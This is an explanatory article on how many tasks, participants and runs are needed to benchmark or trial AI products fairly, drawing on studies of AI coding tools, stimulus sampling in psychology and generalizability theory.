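Suppose two emails each take 10 minutes to answer by hand. The first takes 2 minutes to read and 8 minutes to answer with a long apology. The second takes 8 minutes of searching through old orders and 2 minutes of writing. If an AI draft button cuts writing time by three-quarters, the first email takes 4 minutes and the second takes 8.5. The two emails would seem equally hard if we only timed people working without AI, but the second takes more than twice as long with the button.

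The order can even reverse. An email that takes 6 minutes of searching and 1 minute of writing is quicker than the apology when both are written by hand, but slower when both are written with the button.

Pass rates have the same problem. Half of participants may answer an email correctly without AI, but 95% may do so with either of two AI products, which leaves little room to measure a difference between the products.

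Pass rates for AI alone are no substitute, because, as Chang and colleagues found, users change the results.

The best solution is to pilot the task under each condition the study will include, as Google did with four engineers using AI and four without. Times and pass rates should be kept separate for each condition, because an average of the two describes neither group. Recording each session also shows how much time people spend reading, searching, writing and checking. If they spend nearly all of it on work the product can't do, the task will show little benefit, however long it takes.

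## What can a single task show?

A trial with one well-made task can show whether a product helped people do that task, but teams usually want to know more. Google, for example, wanted to know what its AI features were worth, but all its evidence came from one C++ logging service. Paradis and colleagues give three reasons for using a single task. An engineer who did it twice, with and without AI, would be faster the second time because of practice. The team had found it very hard to design even one task that engineers with different backgrounds could do, and had no time to design another of similar complexity. Each participant was already spending up to four hours on the study, so a second coding session wasn't practical.

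### Did Google need to use only one task?

People improve with practice, which is a good reason not to have them repeat the same task. In a study described in *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents* (2025), people did one physical task, such as following a recipe, three times: once unaided, once with paper instructions and once with an AI agent. The researchers used all six possible orders, so each condition had an equal share of first, second and third attempts. But someone who has already done the task twice has little use for instructions, so the researchers also had to look at first attempts and repeats separately.

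Two different tasks avoid most of this problem. In a *counterbalanced* design, each person does one task with AI and the other without, and the researchers vary which task comes first and which one gets the AI. Suppose task A takes 60 minutes by hand and task B takes 90. AI saves 15 minutes on either, and practice saves 10 minutes on whichever comes second. The four possible sequences then give these results:

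| First task | Second task | Apparent saving from AI |
|---|---|---|
| A with AI, 45 minutes | B by hand, 80 minutes | 35 minutes |
| A by hand, 60 minutes | B with AI, 65 minutes | −5 minutes |
| B with AI, 75 minutes | A by hand, 50 minutes | −25 minutes |
| B by hand, 90 minutes | A with AI, 35 minutes | 55 minutes |

Each row's estimate is wrong, but the estimates average 15 minutes, which is the true saving. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) used this design with two programming tasks and randomly assigned participants to the four sequences.

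Working with AI first can still change how people approach the second task. A team can check for this by looking only at each person's first task, since those results form an ordinary between-subject trial.

The example also addresses part of Google's point about difficulty. The average is still correct even though task B takes 50% longer than task A. *Toward Inclusive AI-Driven Development* (2025) used two Python tasks designed to be comparable, and pilot participants rated them as similarly difficult. Matching the tasks this way is sensible, but a counterbalanced trial doesn't require it. If AI saves more time on one task than on the other, the trial measures the average of the two savings.

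Google's concern about participants' time is reasonable for each engineer but not for the trial as a whole. If a between-subject trial needs $N$ people, a counterbalanced one needs about

$$N \times \frac{1-\rho}{2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the same person's times on the two tasks. Google's trial would have needed about 260 engineers to have an 80% chance of detecting the saving it estimated. At four hours each, that is 1,040 hours. If $\rho$ were 0.5, 65 engineers doing two tasks would be enough. Even at 6.5 hours each, they would need only about 420 hours in total. With no correlation at all, the total would be 845 hours. Nobody knows the real correlation, because each engineer did only one task, and it may be much harder to find people who will give up most of a working day.

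Shorter tasks are another option. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), participants had two hours for two security tasks, one with GitHub Copilot and one without. They were paid even if they didn't get everything working, which is acceptable in a study of code security but would make time on task an unreliable measure. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), each participant reviewed six pieces of code, three with AI and three without.

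Google could also have given half of its engineers one task and half another, and then randomly assigned AI within each half. Nobody would have practiced or stayed longer, and the tasks wouldn't have needed to be equally hard. The estimate of the average saving would have been about as precise as with one task. Of Google's reasons for using a single task, only the work of designing and piloting a second one would still have applied, though the pilot of the first task showed that this work is considerable.

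### One example of each kind

Psychologists have long argued about how many examples an experiment needs. Wells and Windschitl (1999), in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, criticize studies that use one person or object to represent a whole category. Suppose researchers want to know whether people give men more space than women in a shopping mall. They have one man and one woman stand in an aisle, and measure how far away hundreds of shoppers walk. If shoppers give the man more space, they may be avoiding him in particular rather than men in general. Wells and Windschitl say the effective sample size in such a study is one, however many shoppers walk past.

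Their main example comes from research on whether jurors find children less credible than adults. Most studies had used one or two witnesses of each age, and some found children less credible, some more credible and others no different. Wells and two colleagues therefore used 42 witnesses: 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults. Seven mock jurors rated each witness, for a total of 294 jurors. Witnesses of the same age differed from each other far more than the age groups did. A randomly chosen eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a randomly chosen adult.

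An experiment with only one child and one adult would have compared two individuals. With enough jurors, it would probably have found a statistically significant difference between them, but which one was more credible would have depended on the two people the researchers had picked. Using two of each is only slightly better. If age makes no difference, there is still a one-in-three chance that both children will be more credible than both adults, or both less credible.

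More participants can even make matters worse. Suppose adults are more credible on average, but the researchers happen to choose a very convincing child and an unconvincing adult. With few participants, they might find no clear difference, but with many they will confidently conclude that children are more credible. Wells and Windschitl call this a *diametrical error*. In one of their examples, where the two groups' ratings overlap by about half, it would happen in 11% of random pairings.

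Wells and Windschitl also tested whether psychologists notice the problem. They emailed out a description of a fictional study, and 48 faculty members, 72 graduate students and 106 undergraduates replied. In the fictional study, a man and a woman asked 1,020 people for directions. The man got help 88% of the time and the woman 57%, and the researcher concluded that gender made the difference. Although the email asked for flaws, 92% of the faculty didn't point out that the study had used only one man and one woman. When another version of the description named the two people as Frank Miller and Judy Tendore, 63% of the faculty noticed, as did 46% of the graduate students but only 8% of the undergraduates.

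The same trick reveals gaps in conclusions from studies of AI. In a trial of GitHub Copilot, "Copilot made programmers faster at writing a toy web server" describes the result. Generalizing this to "AI makes programmers faster" assumes that Copilot represents all AI tools and that this one task represents all programming.

*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* has a milder version of this problem. It compares code of three sizes but uses only two pieces of each size. If reviewers find the long code especially tiring, the reason might be its length or something specific to those two pieces.

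### When both groups do the same task

Wells and Windschitl make an exception that covers most product benchmarks. If the same stimulus appears in every condition, its peculiarities can't explain a difference between the conditions. The mall study compared the man with the woman, so the stimulus differed between conditions. Google's trial compared work with AI to work without it, and both groups wrote the same logging service, so any oddity in the task affected both.

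A trial of this kind can therefore support a causal claim about AI's effect on that task, and the sample size for that claim is the number of engineers. For a claim about programming in general, however, the trial has a sample of one task, and its confidence interval doesn't reflect how the saving varies between tasks. If a draft button cuts writing time by 50% for some emails and 10% for others, a trial with 10,000 people and one email will measure the saving for that email very precisely but won't show how much the button saves on the others.

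This matters more when the effect varies more. In *Stimulus Plots*, Simonsohn (2025) reanalyzed an experiment on whether people prefer a partner who stands in an expansive pose. The same potential partners appeared in both poses, so the comparison was fair. On average, participants chose the Black potential partners almost equally often in the two poses (23% and 22% of the time). But they chose one of these men 47% of the time in the constricted pose and 13% in the expansive one. The pose had a statistically significant effect, in one direction or the other, for about half of the Black partners. A researcher who had photographed only one of them could easily have found a large effect and learned nothing about the average.

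Using one task to compare two products is riskier than using it to compare AI with no AI. Suppose one email program is good at finding facts in old orders, and another is better at calming angry customers. The late-order email mostly needs facts, so the first program will do better. That result is fair for that email, since both programs were given the same one. But the second might do better on a furious complaint, and then a company that bought the first program to handle complaints would have made a mistake.

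A single task is less reliable for comparing two AI products than for comparing AI with working by hand. Suppose AI saves an average of 30% of the time spent on an email, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between emails. If the savings follow a bell curve, AI would be slower than working by hand on only about one email in 700. Now suppose one AI product saves an average of 5 points more than another, and this gap varies between emails with the same standard deviation. The worse product would then save more time on 31% of emails. If the team tests only one of these emails, recruiting more people will make it more confident that the worse product is better.

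The choice of email is rarely random either. A team that knows its product well will tend to think of tasks the product handles well, even when the team is trying to be fair. If a team can run only one task to compare two products, someone without a stake in the result should choose it before trying either product.

### Three trials, three tasks

The best-known trials of AI coding tools show that results from different single tasks are hard to compare. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* describes the GitHub Copilot trial, which ran in May and June 2022. The researchers assigned 45 freelancers to use Copilot and 50 to work without it. Both groups had to write a server, which only had to read a request as text and return the right response, without handling real network traffic. Twelve tests checked the result. Participants earned $160 if they finished within 30 minutes and $20 if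 they took more than 150.

In each group, 35 people completed the task and the closing survey. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161, a reduction of 55.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 21% to 89%. Two years later, Google estimated a 21% reduction in time.

Paradis and colleagues suggest that the difference comes mainly from the participants, and possibly from the tools. The GitHub trial recruited from a freelancing website, so its programmers probably varied more in skill and experience than Google's engineers. They may be right, but the tasks also differed greatly. Toy web servers are a common exercise, so the model behind Copilot had probably seen many examples in training. The logging service depended on Google's own code and systems, which participants had to search to understand what to do. The GitHub participants also had a strong financial reason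 to accept any working suggestion, while Google's engineers weren't paid for speed.

Chance could also explain the gap. The interval for Google's estimate extends to a 40% saving, so any true saving between 21% and 40% would fit both trials. If the true savings were equal, two trials of this size would still differ by this much roughly 10% to 15% of the time.

Testing whether the participants were responsible would require changing them and keeping everything else the same, which nobody appears to have done. Google could have asked some of its engineers to write GitHub's web server, since the paper prints the full instructions. If they also saved about 56% of their time, the task would be a more likely explanation than the participants.

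*Echoes of AI* adds a third task. In its first phase, from October 2024 to January 2025, volunteers added a feature to a Java web application for finding recipes. The application had about 2,500 lines of code. Participants who used AI chose their own tools, most often GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor. The median time was 30.7% shorter for the 39 solutions written with AI than for the 37 written without it.

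| | GitHub Copilot | Google | *Echoes of AI*, first phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2022 | 2024 | 2024–25 |
| Participants | Freelancers, mostly in India and Pakistan | Google engineers | Volunteers, mostly professional programmers |
| Task | Toy web server in JavaScript | Logging service in C++ | New feature for a Java web application |
| Tools | Copilot | Three Google features | Participants' choice |
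| Random assignment to AI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Time saved | 55.8% of the mean | 21%, from a regression on log times | 30.7% of the median |

The 30.7% is weaker evidence than the other two figures. The researchers put people who preferred working with AI in the AI group to reduce rule-breaking. They make no causal claim about this phase. About half of the recorded times were participants' own estimates, because many people took breaks and the software couldn't tell when they were working.

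The first phase offers some support for Google's view that the participants matter. Everyone did the same task, but the paper's statistical model estimates that habitual users of AI had a saving as large as the one in the GitHub trial. The paper gives this estimate as 56% in one place and about 60% in another. However, the model's range is 31% to 77%, and habitual users may differ from other programmers in ways the model doesn't include.

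The second phase was a randomized trial of whether code written with AI is harder to work with. New participants each extended one of the programs from the first phase without using AI. The trial therefore compared programs, as the jury research compared witnesses. The researchers used about 50 different programs. With only one written with AI and one written without it, they would mostly have compared two programmers. The median time was 136 minutes for code written with AI and 173 for the rest, but the interval for the difference ran from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. The trial is inconclusive about speed, but its design was right for the question.

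In all three tasks, people had to build something new with a clear finishing point, in code they hadn't seen before. Together, the results make it likely that the AI tools of 2022 to 2024 sped up this kind of work. They are much weaker evidence that the tools help with finding a fault in a program that someone has maintained for years. One student in *Echoes of AI* found AI good at new features but "terrible at bug-fixing". This is only one person's experience, but it suggests that a debugging task might have given a different result.

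The other two savings, like Google's 21%, are now mainly of historical interest. The GitHub trial tested a version of Copilot that only suggested code as people typed.

### When is one task enough?

One task can be enough for a narrow feature. If a button only converts meeting times to the recipient's time zone, one email with a few different times may cover nearly everything the button does. Wells and Windschitl accept a single stimulus when other examples couldn't plausibly give meaningfully different results. A button that drafts replies of any kind doesn't meet this condition.

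A product may also have one dominant use. If 80% of a shop's incoming mail is about late orders, a late-order email is an obvious choice, but the team should check that the one it picks is typical. Wells and Windschitl warn that people tend to pick an ideal example instead of an average one, as when researchers choose Beethoven to represent classical music. The team could time how long staff spend on each of 100 real late-order emails and base its task on one near the middle. That email would be typical only in how long it takes to answer by hand, and AI may still help with it much more or less than average.

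The other good case for a single task is an expensive study of people whose conclusion is limited to that task. Google's trial fits if the conclusion is that three AI features probably helped its engineers write a logging service faster. Paradis and colleagues call the trial "only one data point" and warn against assuming that the same saving applies elsewhere. A team should name the product and the task in the headline, because readers will repeat the percentage without the warnings. It should also record how it chose the task. *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined*, the research paper behind Simonsohn's article, says that psychologists rarely document how they select their stimuli and that this makes hidden flaws more likely.

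Running the same task again can't show that the result applies to other tasks. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that a repeat study should use new stimuli as well as new people, in case the original result depended on a quirk of the stimuli. But a team tracking progress has to keep its task fixed. It can run the old task to measure change and add a new one to see whether the change appears there too.

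Google's reasons for using one task hardly apply to the maker of the email program, since a second email takes only an hour or two to write and 15 minutes to answer. Suppose the maker has 120 participants, about enough to detect a 70-second saving like the one in the phone study. It could give half of them the late-order email and the other half a complaint about a faulty product, and randomly assign the draft button within each half. The estimate of the average saving would be about as precise as with one email. But if the button saved 70 seconds on one email and nothing on the other, the trial would detect the difference between the emails less than a third of the time. A second email makes the result less dependent on one odd choice of email, but the maker would need more emails or many more people to learn how much the saving varies.

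## How many tasks does a battery need?

A battery combines the results of several tasks, and it needs enough of them that the combined result wouldn't change much if the team had picked others. The number depends mainly on the *task-by-product interaction*, which is how much the gap between two products varies from task to task. If one email program beat its rival by 10 percentage points on every email, a single email would show the gap, but if it won by 30 points on some emails and lost by 10 on others, the team would have to test many to estimate the average gap.

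### The error of an average gap

Suppose a team tests two email programs on $k$ emails and runs each program $r$ times on every email. The true gap between the programs varies from email to email, with variance $\sigma_{TP}^2$. The measured gap on each email also contains luck. A single pass-or-fail run has a variance of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the pass rate, so one run of each program contributes

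$$\sigma_R^2 = p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)$$

Averaging $r$ runs divides this by $r$, and averaging the gaps on $k$ separately chosen emails divides both kinds of variance by $k$. The standard error of the average gap is therefore

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{TP}^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{k\,r}}$$

The product $kr$ is the total number of runs of each program. More runs on the same emails shrink the second term but don't change the first.

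If each program runs 200 times, pass rates are near 50%, and the true gap has a standard deviation of 15 points across emails, then $\sigma_R^2$ is 0.5. With one email, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.15^2 + 0.5/200}$, or 15.8 points. The last column of the table below gives the chance that the weaker program scores higher when the true average gap is 10 points.

| Emails | Runs per email | Standard error | Wrong program leads |
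|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 15.8 points | 26% |
| 5 | 40 | 8.4 points | 12% |
| 10 | 20 | 6.9 points | 7% |
| 20 | 10 | 6.0 points | 5% |
| 200 | 1 | 5.1 points | 3% |

The first 20 emails bring most of the benefit, because 200 runs leave an error of 5 points however the team divides them. To do much better, the team needs more runs as well as more emails. For an 80% chance of detecting the 10-point gap, it would need roughly these numbers:

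| Emails | Runs of each program |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | No number is enough |
| 25 | 1,800 |
| 30 | 1,100 |
| 50 | 650 |
| 100 | 490 |
| 200 | 440 |

Since a good email takes an hour or two to write and a run costs little, 30 to 50 emails looks like a sensible compromise. Detecting a 5-point gap would take about 73 emails, even with unlimited runs.

A team can calculate the standard error afterwards without knowing either variance, by dividing the standard deviation of the per-email gaps by $\sqrt{k}$. In the example with 20 emails, the measured gaps would have a standard deviation of about 27 points, so the standard error would be $27/\sqrt{20}$, or about 6.0 points. With only one email, the team can't calculate a standard deviation, so it can't estimate what is probably its largest error.

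The formula applies only if both programs get the same emails. If each got its own set of 20, one set might be easier. With pass rates that vary between emails by 25 points, using separate sets would raise the standard error from about 6 points to nearly 10.

It also assumes that the team chose the emails independently. Suppose the 15-point spread comes from a 12-point spread between kinds of email and a 9-point spread within each kind ($12^2 + 9^2 = 15^2$). If all 20 emails were about late orders, the standard error for email in general would be about 12 points, only slightly better than the 15 points for a single email.

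### Generalizability theory

Educational researchers faced this problem when schools began adding practical tasks to multiple-choice tests. They used *generalizability theory*, which treats a score as a sample from all the scores a person might have received with other tasks or raters, or on other days. It splits the variation in scores into parts, such as differences between people, differences between tasks, and interactions between the two.

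To rank people, a tester wants the differences between people to be large compared with everything that could change their order. A task that is harder for everyone does no harm. A task that happens to suit one person does, and this is the person-by-task interaction. If one rater marks $n$ tasks, and raters agree closely, the reliability of the average score has the same form as in the earlier formula for chatbot runs, with tasks in place of runs:

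$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_e^2/n}$$

where $\sigma_p^2$ is the variance between people, and $\sigma_e^2$ combines the person-by-task interaction with unexplained variation.

If one task gives a reliability of 0.3, $\sigma_e^2$ is 2.33 times $\sigma_p^2$. With ten tasks, that ratio falls to 0.233 and the reliability rises to $1/1.233$, or 0.81. Reaching the usual target of 0.8 takes $4(1-\rho_1)/\rho_1$ tasks, where $\rho_1$ is the reliability of one task.

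*Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, 1993) applied the theory to 186 American fifth and sixth graders, who each did three science tasks. They found out which paper towel absorbs the most water, worked out which electrical parts were inside six sealed boxes, and tested whether sow bugs prefer damp or dry surroundings and whether they prefer light or dark. The variance estimates come from smaller groups, such as 50 of these pupils, and the report compares them with results from other tests.

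| Test | People | Person-by-task share of variation | Reliability of one task | Tasks for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science | 50 | 82% | 0.15 | 23 |
| School mathematics | 105 | 49% | 0.21 | 15 |
| California science test | 120 | 48% | 0.32 | 8 |
| Navy machinists | 26 | 60% | 0.19 | 17 |
| Marine riflemen | 150 | 55% | 0.12 | 35 |

The choice of task was the main source of error in all five. (The formula above gives 29 tasks for the Marines. A small disagreement between raters, which extra tasks can't average out, would explain the higher figure.) Making the tasks more alike didn't solve the problem either, because pupils who did well on one of the six sealed boxes often did badly on another.

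Raters made little difference, and Shavelson and colleagues concluded that one well-trained rater might be enough. This may not hold for AI judges. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) gives an example with simulated data in which AI models mark short written requests. Having one model mark each request five times raises reliability only from 0.74 to 0.78, while having three different models mark it once each raises reliability to 0.87. These simulated results only illustrate the method, but a team can easily check whether adding a second judge changes its own results.

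### Was it the task or the day?

In most of these studies, each person did each task only once. If a pupil did badly with the sow bugs, the reason might have been the task or the day. Lee Cronbach, who helped create generalizability theory, and three colleagues pointed out in 1997 that the design couldn't separate the two. A later article, *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, reanalyzed the data, confirmed their point and found that both sources of error were large.

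There was already a sign of this in the 1993 report, in which 26 pupils did two of the tasks in May and again in October. The person-by-task interaction explained 32% of the variation in their scores, and another 59% came from pupils doing better on one task in May and on the other in October. Stable differences between pupils explained only 4%, partly because nearly all of them scored well.

The correction barely changes the projected numbers of tasks, because adding tasks reduces both kinds of error. It does weaken the case for one proposed shortcut, sorting tasks into similar groups and sampling from each. Sorting can reduce the error from the choice of task, but not the error from day-to-day variation in performance.

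Running software a second time serves the same purpose as testing pupils on a second day, and is much easier to arrange. A team that runs every email once through two programs can still estimate the average difference between them. But to show that one program is better at handling a particular complaint, the team has to repeat that complaint enough times to rule out luck.

### Why more participants can't replace tasks

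When a battery has few tasks, recruiting more people to do them often won't resolve an uncertain result. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) shows that when an experiment has few stimuli (here, tasks), its statistical power rises with the number of participants but levels off below 100%.

Their example is an experiment with a medium-sized true effect and different stimuli in each condition. If it uses eight faces, and differences between faces account for 30% of the variation in responses, then under the formula for this design, statistical power cannot exceed about 20%, even with thousands of participants. With 32 faces, the limit is about 70%.

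A product benchmark has an advantage because it uses the same tasks in both conditions, so only variation in the gap between conditions matters. But the number of tasks still limits what it can show. Suppose a draft button saves an average of 70 seconds per email, with a standard deviation of 70 seconds between emails. With five emails and unlimited participants, the team would have about a 40% chance of showing that the button saves time on email in general. With ten emails, the chance would be about 80%.

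An analysis that ignores the choice of tasks will hide the problem. Suppose the two email programs are equally good on average. A standard test based only on the 200 runs of each should report a difference 5% of the time. With one email, it would report one 54% of the time, and with 20 emails, 10%. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) cites warnings about this going back to 1973, including the one by Wells and Windschitl. It recommends *mixed models*, which are regressions that can account for variation between stimuli as well as between people.

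The "risky shift" is the idea that people make riskier decisions after discussing them in a group. Almost all research on it used one set of stimuli, which turned out to be highly unrepresentative, as *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recounts. New studies usually reused these stimuli with new participants, so the finding could look well replicated even though the flaw remained.

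Participants don't all have to do every task. Judd and colleagues describe a study with 30 people who each give 15 responses. If everyone sees the same stimuli, the study covers 15 stimuli. If three groups of ten each get their own set, it covers 45, and if every person gets a different set, it covers 450. This can increase power greatly without giving anyone extra work. *Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs* also considers ways to give each person only part of a large set. It cites simulations suggesting that small effects may need more than 100 stimuli, and doing them all would tire participants.

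The email maker from the previous section had 120 participants, each answering one email. If reply times vary as they did in the phone study, and the saving varies by 70 seconds between emails, the standard error of the average saving would be 74 seconds with one email, 40 with five and 29 with 20. Writing 19 more emails might take a week, but no realistic number of extra participants would reduce the error to 29 seconds with only one email.

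### The case for five to ten tasks

*Stimulus Sampling Reimagined*, by Simonsohn, Andres Montealegre and Ioannis Evangelidis, argues that researchers should choose stimuli to rule out other explanations of an effect, instead of trying to represent every stimulus they left out. For that purpose, five to ten well-chosen stimuli can be more than enough. The consistency of the results matters most, so researchers should plot the effect for each stimulus and look into the odd ones.

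One of Simonsohn's examples is an experiment on whether people find it more acceptable to reveal someone's secret wrongdoing if it was intentional. Participants read 20 pairs of stories, and the average rating rose from 2.55 for accidental acts to 3.20 for intentional ones. Nearly half of the pairs showed no effect. The largest effect came from a story about a man who cut himself, either on purpose or while chopping vegetables. Participants may have wanted to reveal his secret to get him help rather than to punish wrongdoing. More stories would have made the average more precise, but someone would still have had to look at that story to spot the problem.

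The same habit is useful in a product benchmark. If a draft button does far better on one email than on the others, the team may find that somebody left an old reply in the mailbox for it to copy.

Consistent results across tasks can also be evidence. If a program wins on all ten of ten randomly chosen emails, the team can be 95% confident that it would win on at least 74% of such emails. With five wins out of five, the figure at the same confidence level is only 55%. This inference requires an accurate result for each email, which is practical for software, since 400 runs of each program give a standard error of 3.5 points. Accurate results are much harder to get with people. If 120 participants answered five emails between them, the time saving on each email would have a standard error of 55 seconds, so the study could easily miss a 70-second saving.

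The disagreement over how many tasks to use hardly matters when the budget is small. At 200 runs of each program, using 10 emails instead of 200 raises the standard error only from 5.1 to 6.9 points. At 2,000 runs, it raises the error from 1.9 to 5.0 points, so the extra emails are clearly worth having.

Simonsohn is right that a team should look at every task, and that a careless choice of tasks can ruin a large battery. But the advice to use five to ten tasks comes from experiments that test what causes an effect. Someone buying an email program wants to know how it will do on their own mail, including emails that weren't in the test. Asking for "well-chosen" tasks also lets a product's maker choose the emails that the product handles best.

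### Hundreds of questions, or more kinds of work?

Some AI benchmarks need far more tasks than the school tests did. In *FLAVOURBENCH*, Chen and Hayretci (2026) gave 27 AI models the same 534 cooking questions, each asking for the best three of eight ingredients. A program that represents how ingredients relate to each other scores the answers, so the benchmark measures agreement with that program and may not reflect human taste. The reliability was 0.936, and they estimate that 329 questions would give 0.90. By the formula above, 0.80 would take about 146 questions.

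These numbers are high partly because choosing three ingredients reveals much less than a 15-minute experiment, and partly because the models were so similar, with 16 of the 27 scoring between 60 and 66 out of 100. Reliability depends on how large the differences between products are relative to the noise, so the same battery will be less reliable for a group of similar products. A team can't copy 329 from this benchmark, or 23 from the school science test, without considering how different its own products are.

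A battery with high overall reliability may also fail to identify the best product. In Chen and Hayretci's study, Grok 4.6 scored 65.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 65.0. When they drew random subsets of about half the questions, the rankings closely matched the full ranking, but Grok stayed first in only 46.1% of the subsets. Even with all 534 questions, they could tell apart only 101 of the 351 pairs of models.

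More questions also can't make up for too few kinds of question. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports 60,112 scored answers from six models, each used directly and in three harnesses. The four safety benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, flattery of the user and needless refusals. The interaction between model and benchmark made up 58.8% of the random variance in an analysis of average scores, but only 1.9% of the variation among individual answers. Averaging over tens of thousands of answers had removed most of the other noise, but the interaction could be averaged over only four benchmarks.

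A combined safety score had a reliability of 0.251, and Gringras projects only 0.51 for a study with 12 benchmarks and eight harnesses. At that rate, reaching 0.80 would take more than 40 benchmarks. These estimates are very rough because the analysis could include only five of the models. The 95% interval for the reliability runs from 0 to 0.879, and leaving out the flattery benchmark raises the estimate to 0.58. Gringras reasonably concludes that a single safety score shouldn't decide whether a company releases a model, but the data don't show that every such score is useless.

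In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) found stronger evidence for variety by studying nine agent benchmarks. They estimate that testing models on a single benchmark gives a reliability of about 0.44 for ranking them on agent work in general. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine raises it to 0.75. Running all nine in full cost more than $47,000, but running about 14 tasks from each would give a reliability of about 0.71 for $8,144.

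An email team can use the same approach by listing the kinds of mail its users receive and taking a few examples of each. Suppose, as before, that the gap varies by 12 points between kinds and 9 points within them. With 200 runs of each program, the standard error is 10 points if the 20 emails come from two kinds and 6.6 points if they come from ten.

### How the purpose changes the number

A battery's reliability depends on what it is used to rank. Hardy and colleagues calculated that the nine benchmarks had reliabilities between 0.935 and 0.994 for ranking complete systems, meaning a model in a particular harness, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for ranking models regardless of harness. The lowest figure was for Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 web-browsing tasks. An unlimited number of similar tasks would raise it only to 0.153, so testing with more harnesses would help more than adding tasks.

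This helps people who are comparing products, since a product includes its harness. But the result doesn't show which company has the better model.

Ranking usually needs fewer tasks than measuring a level of performance, because a set of unusually easy tasks raises every score without changing the order. Shavelson and colleagues calculated that, with 100 pupils per school, the California science test would need five tasks to rank schools with a reliability of 0.80, but 12 to estimate each school's actual level equally well. The smaller sets of agent tasks that Ndzomga selected also preserved rankings better than scores. A company that wants to advertise "85% of replies correct" therefore needs a larger and more representative battery than a company that only wants to know which of two versions is better.

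The size of the expected difference matters even more. If AI raises the pass rate by 30 points on average, and the gain varies by 15 points between emails, six emails and 200 replies in each condition are probably enough. Two competing AI products will rarely differ by that much, and the calculation for a 10-point difference gave 30 to 50 emails.

The team also has to decide which tasks it wants to draw conclusions about. A firm that sends the same five standard emails every day can test only those five. It can ignore the variation between them because it has no other emails to generalize to, so it needs only enough runs to get a reliable result on each. If the firm later starts handling complaints, the old result won't measure how well the product handles them.

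### Weighting the tasks

A total score depends on the weight of each task as well as on the products. As with the mix of simple and difficult emails in the earlier example, changing the mix of subjects can reverse the order of two programs. If one program is 10 points ahead on late orders and 15 points behind on complaints, it wins only when late orders make up more than 60% of the total.

Weights matter most when the products' scores are close. Chen and Hayretci tried 696 ways of weighting their three families of questions, with each family counting for between 20% and 50% of the total. The rank correlation with the equally weighted order never fell below 0.980, but some weightings put Gemini first instead of Grok, so someone who chose the weights after seeing the results could have decided which of the two came first.

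Uneven weights also reduce the benefit of having many tasks. The effective number of tasks is $1/\sum w_j^2$, where the weights $w_j$ add up to 1. If one email has half of the total weight and 19 others share the rest equally, the effective number is only 3.8. In the example with 200 runs of each program, the standard error rises from 6.0 to 13.8 points. Giving more of the runs to the heavily weighted email lowers it to 9.2 points. A team that cares this much about one kind of email should write several of that kind and divide the weight among them.

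Averaging results across tasks can weight them in ways that are easy to miss. Suppose one email takes 2 minutes to write by hand and another takes 20, and a draft button halves the time for the short email but doesn't change the time for the long one. The average percentage saving is 25%, but the total time falls only from 22 minutes to 21, a saving of less than 5%. The average percentage weights the two emails equally, while the total weights the long email ten times as much. If users get equal numbers of both emails, the saving in total time is the share of their email time that the button saves.

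## What happens to a comparison when products and their users change?

A battery's results describe only the products that a team tested and the people who used them. If the team repeats the test a year later, the product will have improved. The users will also have had more practice with AI and will expect more from it, and some will no longer want to work without it. METR had this problem when it tried to update a well-known trial of AI coding tools after only a few months.

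### METR's first trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a trial that ran from February to June 2025. The 16 participants were programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each listed real jobs that their project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each job would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each job. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour.

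Becker and colleagues chose real work because they doubted that artificial tasks show much about AI's effect in practice. For example, they criticize the GitHub Copilot trial for using a toy web server, which is unlike most programming. They also didn't want to count output, because AI can make code longer, or split one job into several, without getting more done. Defining each job before the coin toss avoided most of this problem, though developers still wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of predicted work when they could use AI.

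Nobody did the same job twice, so the comparison relied on averages over 246 jobs, 136 with AI and 110 without. The jobs with AI took 34% longer, but the developers' predictions suggested that those jobs were slightly harder to begin with. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated that AI made the work take 19% longer, with an interval from 2% to 39%. A fixed task needs no such adjustment, because everyone does the same work.

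The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Screen recordings show that with AI, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, but more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues think the developers' deep knowledge of their projects also limited how much AI could help, and they warn against applying the result to other settings or later tools.

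### The second trial

METR started again in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who did more than 800 tasks between them.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

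Both later estimates are consistent with AI making no difference. But between the +19% estimate and the −18% estimate, the time a task took with AI, relative to the time without it, fell by 31%. If the two estimates are independent, the interval for that fall is about 5% to 50%, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Better tools and more practice could have contributed, but so could changes in who took part and which tasks they submitted.

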